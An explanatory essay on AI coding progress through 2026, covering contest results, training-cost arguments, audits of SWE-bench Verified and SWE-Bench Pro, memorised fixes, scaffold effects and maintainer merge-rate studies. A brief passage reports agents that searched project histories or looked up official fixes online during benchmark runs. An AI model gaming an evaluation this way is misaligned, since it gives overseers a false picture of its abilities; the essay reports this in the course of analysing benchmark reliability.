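In July 2026, OpenAI entered an exhibition match at the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, the Japanese contest site. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system spent about three hours on one problem after several failed attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more compute during the contest. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

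In August, a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 at the IOI under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). Two years earlier, o1-ioi had finished in the middle of the field.

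The best AI systems now have little room left to improve on Codeforces. In July 2026, 网易's *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500* (2026) reported that an agent from Nanjing University and Tsinghua University had a rating above 3500, among the ten best in the world. In November, a Chinese magazine tested commercial models on a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a contest five days earlier. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in about 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about 15 and a half.

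Both programs matched a slow reference program in 10,000 comparisons, although the magazine did not submit them to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution. It tried to test its idea with a small program first, but the magazine had switched off its tools. The human winner had spent 39 minutes on the same problem, but in a contest with six other problems, so the times are not directly comparable.

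### A flat score and a new method

The flat Codeforces percentiles of March 2023 fairly reflected how little more pretraining had improved results on this measure. A forecast that they would stay flat would have been wrong within two years, because developers began using compute to train models to reason. A flat score can show that the current method is no longer helping much, but not how well a different method could do.

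OpenAI changed the training method between GPT-4o and o1, so o1's higher ratings are not evidence that a larger GPT-4o would have reached them. Two NVIDIA models show the effect of the training method more clearly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 IOI and ICPC finals. The model did better on nearly all benchmarks than Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA had built on the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from later training. The contest problems had been public for months, though, so the gold-medal results are weaker evidence than a live result would be.

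NVIDIA also measured how much further training and extra inference each improved scores with the same pretrained model. A small model for contest programming scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems before specialised training and 291 after it. A procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and refines solutions at inference then raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.

Pretraining still matters. Ginsburg also trained a model with 550 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as the small one. It scored 502 on the same problems, even though its contest training included no reinforcement learning. Lin and Cheng listed pretraining among the advances behind Gemini's result. A stronger pretrained model probably makes later training more effective, but contest scores can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

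### Ord's cost argument

Toby Ord accepts that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason brought large gains, but in *How Well Does RL Scale?* he argues that they took a lot of compute and that much of the benefit can't be repeated. In OpenAI's two charts for o1, he found that the score rose about half as much with each tenfold increase in training compute as with each tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, 10 times the training compute would improve the score about as much as 3 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the training compute about as much as 100 times the inference compute.

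Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from one GPT generation to the next had taken roughly 100 times the compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step with inference alone would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Doubling the number of factors of ten, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute for a single GPT-sized step. Reinforcement learning is so inefficient partly because it may give the model only a pass or a fail after thousands of tokens, while pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token.

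The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.10, or 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord took a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that xAI had already reached that point. He estimated that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

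He also argued that most of the gain comes from letting models think for longer. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of this extra thinking recurs every time a model answers. It can be large, as when o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each Codeforces problem.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, but his exchange rate depends on two charts of one model on one mathematics exam, with no compute figures on their axes. It also assumes the training method stays the same. The IOI results give some reason to doubt that longer thinking explains nearly all of the improvement. Under the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 396 and o1-ioi scored 213, and o3 wrote far fewer candidate programs. But *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* doesn't report how long each model reasoned per program, so o3 may have used the compute it saved to reason longer about each one.

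Developers can also reuse the results of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained its larger contest model to imitate reasoning generated by other models. If one expensive training run can supply good examples for many later models, the cost per model falls. This weakens Ord's argument about the cost of each new model, but not his point that improving the best model by the same method becomes steadily more expensive.

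Minaiev's remark about the previous six months suggests that contest results kept improving after October 2025. These results can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for its AtCoder result. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the result came from a more efficient method or from much more compute. Contests also have little room left to measure further gains, since systems now solve every problem in a final or score 535 out of 600.

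### The advantage of checkable answers

Contest programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The problem statement contains everything the model needs, the program is short, and a computer can mark it within seconds. Developers also have many old problems to train on, and NVIDIA used 22,000. The AtCoder problems were an especially good match because they require a lot of thought but relatively little code. Most software work has vaguer goals, larger programs, and no complete set of tests.

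Some of the improvement carried over to software engineering. OpenAI tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 tasks that involve several files and common web frameworks. o1-preview scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored three points higher still, completing 63.9% of tasks on the first attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview gained 8.1 points over GPT-4o, o1 gained another 8.6, and o3 another 22.8. GPT-4.5 gained 7.3 points over GPT-4o, slightly less than o1-preview did.

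But automatic tests score both benchmarks, so these gains show only that reasoning training helps with longer tasks when a computer can check the result. On SWE-Lancer, which tests models on freelance work, the reasoning model o3-mini completed only a third as many jobs as GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training. Much of the money GPT-4.5 earned came from judging human programmers' proposals, a task where skill at contest programming may help little.

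## Why scores levelled off on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

After GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, progress slowed, and by February 2026 the best score was only six points higher. An audit by OpenAI suggested that this was partly because many of the tasks that models still failed had unfair tests. Less than two months later, however, a new model scored well above the limit that the audit implied. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, then turned out to have similar problems.

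### How a SWE-bench task works

Developers who share code on GitHub report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone who fixes an issue submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned past issues and their fixes into a benchmark. In each task, a model gets a project's code as it was before a fix and has to write its own.

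Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Each of these became a task only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The developers' fixes changed 33 lines on average. A computer applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. A typical task has one test of the fix and 51 that check whether the rest of the software still works, and the patch has to pass them all.

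Reusing the developers' tests made it easier to build a large benchmark, but the developers had written each test to check one particular fix. Jimenez and colleagues confirmed that this fix passed but did not check whether other correct fixes would pass too, which later caused much of the benchmark's problems.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the original benchmark

Whole projects were far too long for the models of 2023 to read. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to pick files that seemed relevant to the issue. The model read those files and wrote one patch, without running any code. One easier version of the test gave the model the files that the developers had changed, and another gave it only the code around the changed lines.

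| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Files found by keyword search | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| The files the developers changed | 0.52% | 1.74% |
| Only the code around the changed lines | 1.09% | 3.40% |

To save money, Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the tasks for the first two rows. It solved none of these 574 tasks with the keyword search and ten when given the right files. The zero is weak evidence about GPT-4's skill at fixing bugs, for two reasons. When the search was limited to the amount of text GPT-4 could read, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Also, only 85 of the 573 patches GPT-4 wrote were in a format the computer could apply.

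The last row, which covers all 2,294 tasks, gives the best comparison. GPT-4 solved 78 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 25, a difference of about five standard errors. GPT-4's odds of success were about 3.2 times those of GPT-3.5. Part of that lead came from GPT-4's ability to read longer inputs, since GPT-3.5 wrote patches for only 1,811 of the tasks. Counting only the tasks each model attempted, the ratio is about 2.5, within the 1.8 to 3.0 range from the HumanEval comparisons. In odds, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was therefore about as large here as on short problems, but it amounted to two percentage points because both models scored close to zero.

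Later systems did better partly because developers gave models tools. SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model search a project, edit files and run commands, soon reached 12.5%.

### The slow stretch on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because it had found many unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench. Some issues were too vague, some tests rejected correct fixes, and some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the version of Python. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 of those tasks for the new benchmark.

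Scores on the new version rose quickly at first, then more slowly. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine results that Anthropic reported for its own models, from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each early result was 9 to 16 points above the last, while later gains were between 0.5 and 3.7 points.

The best score from any developer rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Progress was slower than in the previous year but did not stop. The share of failed tasks fell by about a quarter, and the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.4, the same increase as from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

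### OpenAI's audit of the failed tasks

To find out why models were still failing, OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%, had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person:

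- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict. They required particular details of the developers' solution and rejected other correct ones.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked features that the task description did not mention.
- The other seven tasks (5.1%) had various other faults.

One of the over-strict tasks, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's structure, and a user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams left out type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The new tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could make the diagrams show every type hint correctly and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking any diagrams.

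The other main fault is that some tests check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. One such task comes from SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, whose developers fixed three separate problems with one function in a single pull request. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

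The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. Unfair tests were much more likely in those tasks than in the rest of the benchmark. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so they can't be impossible, although some of their tests may be too lenient.

### The noise ceiling

If no honest attempt can pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score is

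(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

This is the benchmark's noise ceiling, the highest score that honest work can be expected to reach when some tasks are faulty. In February 2026 the best model was less than three points below it. The six-point gain looks much better when measured against this ceiling instead of 100%. Models started at 74.9%, which was 8.7 points below the ceiling, and closed more than two-thirds of that gap in six months.

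That would be a neat explanation of the slow stretch, but it depends on models failing all 82 flawed tasks, and they did not. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A more general formula allows for this:

score = (1 − f) · a + f · g

Here f is the share of flawed tasks, a is the model's pass rate on sound tasks, and g is its pass rate on flawed ones. The ceiling of 83.6% applies when a is 1 and g is 0. If the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were among the 82 flawed tasks, then g was about 0.38, and a model with the same g that solved every sound task would score 89.8%.

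The formula also shows that a model scoring close to 84% can still have sound tasks left to solve. Suppose the best model in February 2026 scored 80.9%, and the tasks it passed included 31 flawed ones. It would then have solved about 89% of the sound tasks, leaving about 45 unsolved. Unfair tests made the remaining points harder to win and probably slowed the rise in scores, but models could still have scored higher by solving more of the sound tasks.

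The count of 82 is also a matter of judgement, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a task is unfair when a good engineer might guess the missing detail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites the group's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors, compared with OpenAI's 16.4%. That range would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

### Memorised fixes

The 31 tasks led OpenAI to suspect contamination. One task, from the popular website framework Django, has tests that require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and that it would include the setting. A person who had read Django's release notes could have done the same, but a model without that information would probably have failed.

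OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and official solution for each task, and had it question three other models over 15 turns to test what they had memorised. A second model judged how much new detail each answer contained, and another check excluded cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much.

All three models could reproduce details of some tasks:

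- A version of GPT-5.2 reproduced the added lines of a Django fix after seeing a short piece of the task description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that an astronomy library's developers had changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It gave the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

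OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix on request may not rely on it when working normally. But OpenAI reported evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the description left out. It concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, stopped reporting its own scores on it, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

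### Scores above the ceiling

In April 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. One commenter in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion, had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. In June, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

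If OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks is right, these models must have passed many of them. The fewest a model could have passed is the total number of tasks it passed minus 418, the number of sound tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fewest flawed tasks it can have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 0 of 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 of 82 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 51 of 82 |
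| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 59 of 82 |

Memorised solutions are an obvious possible explanation. To check for them, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the official solution and estimate the probability that it was memorised, based on signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked. A simpler program searched for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every problem for which any of the models it compared had submitted a suspicious patch, and recalculated the scores.

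At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, which left at least 9.6 points of its original 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and added that the model had made similar gains on private tests.

The check looks for patches that resemble the official solution, so it may miss memorisation on the flawed tasks in particular. To pass pylint-4551, a model only needs to remember or guess one function name and can write everything else in its own way, so its patch would probably look original. Anthropic also acknowledged a pattern in the results that would be consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems, which the older models had failed to solve.

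Most of the gain was still probably real. On SWE-Bench Pro, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 24.4 points, and the lead remained after the same check. Anyone who had taken 84% as the limit for models on SWE-bench Verified, or the slow stretch as the end of progress, would have been wrong within two months.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) set out to make a benchmark that was harder and less exposed to contamination. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They noted that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified needed changes to only one or two lines. In SWE-Bench Pro, every solution changes at least ten lines, and the average is 107 lines across four files.

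SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products. Deng and colleagues hoped these licences would keep the code out of training data. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale AI keeps the remaining 858 hidden to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

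Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. They wrote a list of requirements for each task and supplied the names of new functions where the tests depended on them. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these details and 8.4% with only the basic problem description, so about two-thirds of its successes depended on the added information.

At launch, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* listed GPT-5 first with 23.3%, when most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. This 57-point rise is weaker evidence against a plateau than it seems, because the starting score was artificially low. In the launch runs, each attempt had to stop after 50 steps or $2 of computation.

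When Scale AI removed the spending cap and raised the step limit to 250, Claude Sonnet 4's score on the company's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.7%. Measured from 43.7%, the best score rose by about 37 points, which is still very fast.

The best scores then began to get closer together here too. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April 2026, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3% in June. The 2.5-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

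### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had two groups review the flagged tasks.

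In one review, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

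The faults were familiar: over-strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online catalogue of books. The description specified a single space in a piece of text, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

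OpenAI's overall estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken suggests a noise ceiling near 70%. The ceiling would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best score was already above all three figures.

These ceilings are too low, however, because they count tasks with weak tests as impossible to pass, when weak tests let too many patches through. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%, or about 30. Counting these tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. To score 80.3%, Mythos 5 still had to pass at least 26 to 36 of the tasks whose faults should have made good work fail.

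Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a software vendor's page, lists an even higher developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If that figure is accurate, Opus 5.5 passed more than half of the unfair tasks. So on both benchmarks, the noise ceiling predicted poorly how high scores would go. It is more useful because it shows that part of any score above it must come from something other than following the task description.

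### How models pass flawed tasks

Some passes are undeserved because the tests check too little. If a task requires a new feature and the tests barely use it, a half-finished patch can get full credit. Such tasks raise every model's score, including scores below the noise ceiling. Even with good tests, a pass doesn't show that the project's maintainers would accept the patch.

Informed guessing explains other passes. Developers on a project tend to follow conventions for naming functions and arranging code, and a model that has read enough of the project can often predict the names they would choose. OpenAI acknowledged that some models might think of creating `get_annotation` without having seen it. This skill is useful to a programmer joining a project, but the benchmark was not designed to measure it. Luck also helps. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified included every task that o3 failed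 to solve consistently over 64 runs, and o3 may have passed some of those tasks in many of the runs.

A model may also reproduce the official fix from its training data or look it up during the test. Programmers use git to record every change to a project. If the test's copy of the project includes changes made after the issue was reported, a model with access to a command line can find the official fix there.

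*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, describes agents that searched the project's history for the fix or looked for the corrected code online. CAIS replaced the history with a single entry and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways around the test. Epoch AI also deletes the later history and cuts off the network when it runs SWE-bench Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a Chinese model, describes a similar change made to SWE-Bench Pro before the model was tested.

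Testers can prevent copying, unlike memorisation, by changing the set-up. Copying makes old and new scores hard to compare. If one developer has prevented it and another hasn't, the second may report a higher score for a weaker model.

### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it called unreliable. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro just after Anthropic published a table showing Mythos 5 at 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI also ran the audit with its own software and made the final judgements in the agents' review. Its criticism of SWE-bench Verified is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because OpenAI had created that benchmark and admitted that its own model had memorised parts of it.

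The Decoder reports that an outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from an index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 for a different reason. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The company replaced the benchmark with another test, DeepSWE, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 77.

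GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in that index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests, so OpenAI had a lot to gain from the benchmark's removal. But the low score was also out of line with everything else Artificial Analysis had measured, as one would expect if the test was faulty. Artificial Analysis's decision confirms that SWE-Bench Pro was unreliable, but not OpenAI's estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken, because copying can also happen on sound tasks.

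### Higher scores without a new model

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded how it runs SWE-bench Verified. It improved the scaffold and the environment the models work in, and raised the limit on how much text they could read and write. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although nobody had retrained them.

Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. If it had mixed the two sets, the chart would have shown a jump in February 2026 that did not come from better models. An outdated scaffold can have the opposite effect, keeping scores flat even as models improve.

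CAIS measured how much the scaffold matters on SWE-Bench Pro. It ran three OpenAI models in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that offers only a command line, and again in Codex. It also compared its results with the scores developers had reported.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
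| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 was about four points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the developers' own figures, but six points behind when CAIS ran both in Terminus-2. The older GPT-5's scores differed by about 25 points between the two scaffolds, roughly four times the gain on SWE-bench Verified during the period when its scores were rising slowly.

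The scaffold can also change how much a larger model appears to help. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4 nano, its smallest version, by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than three in Codex. A study of scaling that used these scores could find a large benefit or almost none, depending on the scaffold.

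## Whether code that passes the tests is good enough to merge

A project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test because it is clumsy, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In March 2026 a blog essay, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, argued that language models had not improved at programming for over a year when judged by whether maintainers would merge their patches. The essay reinterpreted data that the evaluation group METR had published a few days earlier.

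### METR's maintainer study

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

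| Model | Release | Patches that passed the tests (95 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 |

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they accepted patches for only one task. The assumption may still be slightly too strict, since OpenAI audited the benchmark and found overly strict tests in about a tenth of it.

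The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. Maintainers disagree about style, and these four had no automatic checks to consult. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by this human baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%.

On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.7. The average merge rate m follows from these two gaps, because the adjustment divides m by 0.68 and leaves the test scores alone:

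m/0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2, so m ≈ 23

The models' patches passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged them on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. The software publication LeadDev reports that maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR left this uncertainty out of its error margins. The adjusted merge rate could be anywhere from 28% to 42%. Even 42% is well below the test scores, so this uncertainty does not explain the gap. METR did not take the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review.

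### The claim that merge rates had stopped rising

Entropic Thoughts looked only at the merge rates in METR's chart and saw a possible step up towards the end of 2024, with no improvement after that. It tested this by comparing three descriptions of the data: a steadily rising line, a single step, and a constant rate for the whole period.

The test was leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model, fits the description to the other four, predicts the removed model's merge rate, and repeats this for each model. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant. Their square roots give typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points. The misses are nearly the same, and with five models a small change in one merge rate could reorder them.

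The method also puts the line at a disadvantage here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, and the other four came out within seven months of one another. To predict Claude 3.5 Sonnet's merge rate, the test fits a line to those four models and extends it back further than the period they cover. The resulting error is about six times as large as when the line is fitted to all five models. For a constant, leaving a model out increases the error by only a quarter. The step can't be tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at all, because no other model came before the step and the earlier level can't be estimated without one.

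If the winning constant were literally true, merge rates would not have improved since June 2024, even though the number of patches passing the tests had doubled. The essay's author, who saw a step up in the chart, doesn't seem to have believed that either.

The claim of "over a year" also goes beyond the data. The flat stretch runs from February to September 2025, and the essay appeared in March 2026. In a postscript, the author mentions reports that newer models had improved, but replies that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. That is a fair reason to doubt the reports, but we still don't know whether merge rates rose after September. In Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), a newsletter sent the same month as the essay, the author admitted to being a pessimist who calls a slight upward trend no trend.

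### Whether five models can show a flat line

In METR's trends, merge rates rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than test scores before the adjustment and 9.6 points a year more slowly after it. Applied to these figures, the calculation that gave the average merge rate implies that METR's fitted line for unadjusted merge rates rose by about 12.5 points a year. Sampling error on 95 tasks gives that slope a standard error of about 4 points a year, so merge rates are unlikely to have been flat over the whole period. But most of the rise comes from the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the four later models, which a single jump would explain just as well as a steady increase.

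What happened during 2025 is much harder to see. The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √( Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here σ is the standard error of each merge rate, tᵢ is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. For the last four models, σ is about 4.4 points and the square root is about 0.45 years, so the slope has a standard error of about 10 points a year. Its 95% interval extends almost 20 points a year in each direction.

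If merge rates had kept rising at 12.5 points a year throughout 2025, a study of this size would have found a statistically significant rise only about one time in four. The data are therefore compatible with both a flat line and a steady, fairly rapid rise. These figures are rough because all the models attempted the same tasks, which removes some of the noise.

Readers of the essay also objected that it mixed models from different developers, with GPT-5 the only one from OpenAI. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models, and because it comes near the end of the series, it lowers the trend line for a reason that has little to do with time. METR repeated its analysis with only the models that had been the best at their release, which excluded GPT-5. The implied rise in unadjusted merge rates was then about 17 points a year. However, the standard errors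 in this version are very large, and dropping an inconvenient model after seeing the results is also risky.

The selection was inconsistent even among the Claude models, since Opus is Anthropic's larger line and Sonnet a smaller one. Several readers added that the series stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear improvement. The programmers' impressions are weak evidence, but an essay about the previous year should cover the models released in its last months.

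Others thought the standard too strict because any one of several faults can block a merge, so a model could fix most of them before its merge rate rose. METR's data on why patches were rejected give this some support. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

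METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still about half the test scores and still rose about 10 points a year more slowly. So the strict standard doesn't explain why the scores were lower. METR considered its evidence on trends weak, and in scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

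### FrontierCode

Later benchmarks are designed to mark patches on whether maintainers would merge them. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released one called FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed in advance what a patch would need before they would merge it.

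Some requirements are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on. The rest affect only the score. The marking combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check that the patch works, and a language model adjusts them if a correct solution uses different names.
- The model's own new tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that alter more than they should.
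- A language model judges style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

FrontierCode scores a patch zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise by the weighted share of the requirements it satisfies. The overall score is the share of patches that clear the blockers multiplied by the average score of those patches. If 57% of patches clear the blockers and earn 80% on average, the overall score is about 46%. The score therefore understates how often a model would produce a mergeable patch by the benchmark's own standard.

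One task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer had made this a blocker. Few test suites would catch the fault, and some maintainers would probably have merged the patch and fixed it themselves.

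Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode at launch, scoring 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, called Main, and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition calculates that FrontierCode has 81% fewer marking errors than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Unlike in METR's review, a maintainer doesn't read each patch.

### Scores that fell with a new version

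Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on 27 October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of these test thoroughness. If the task description reports a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model has to find and fix both.

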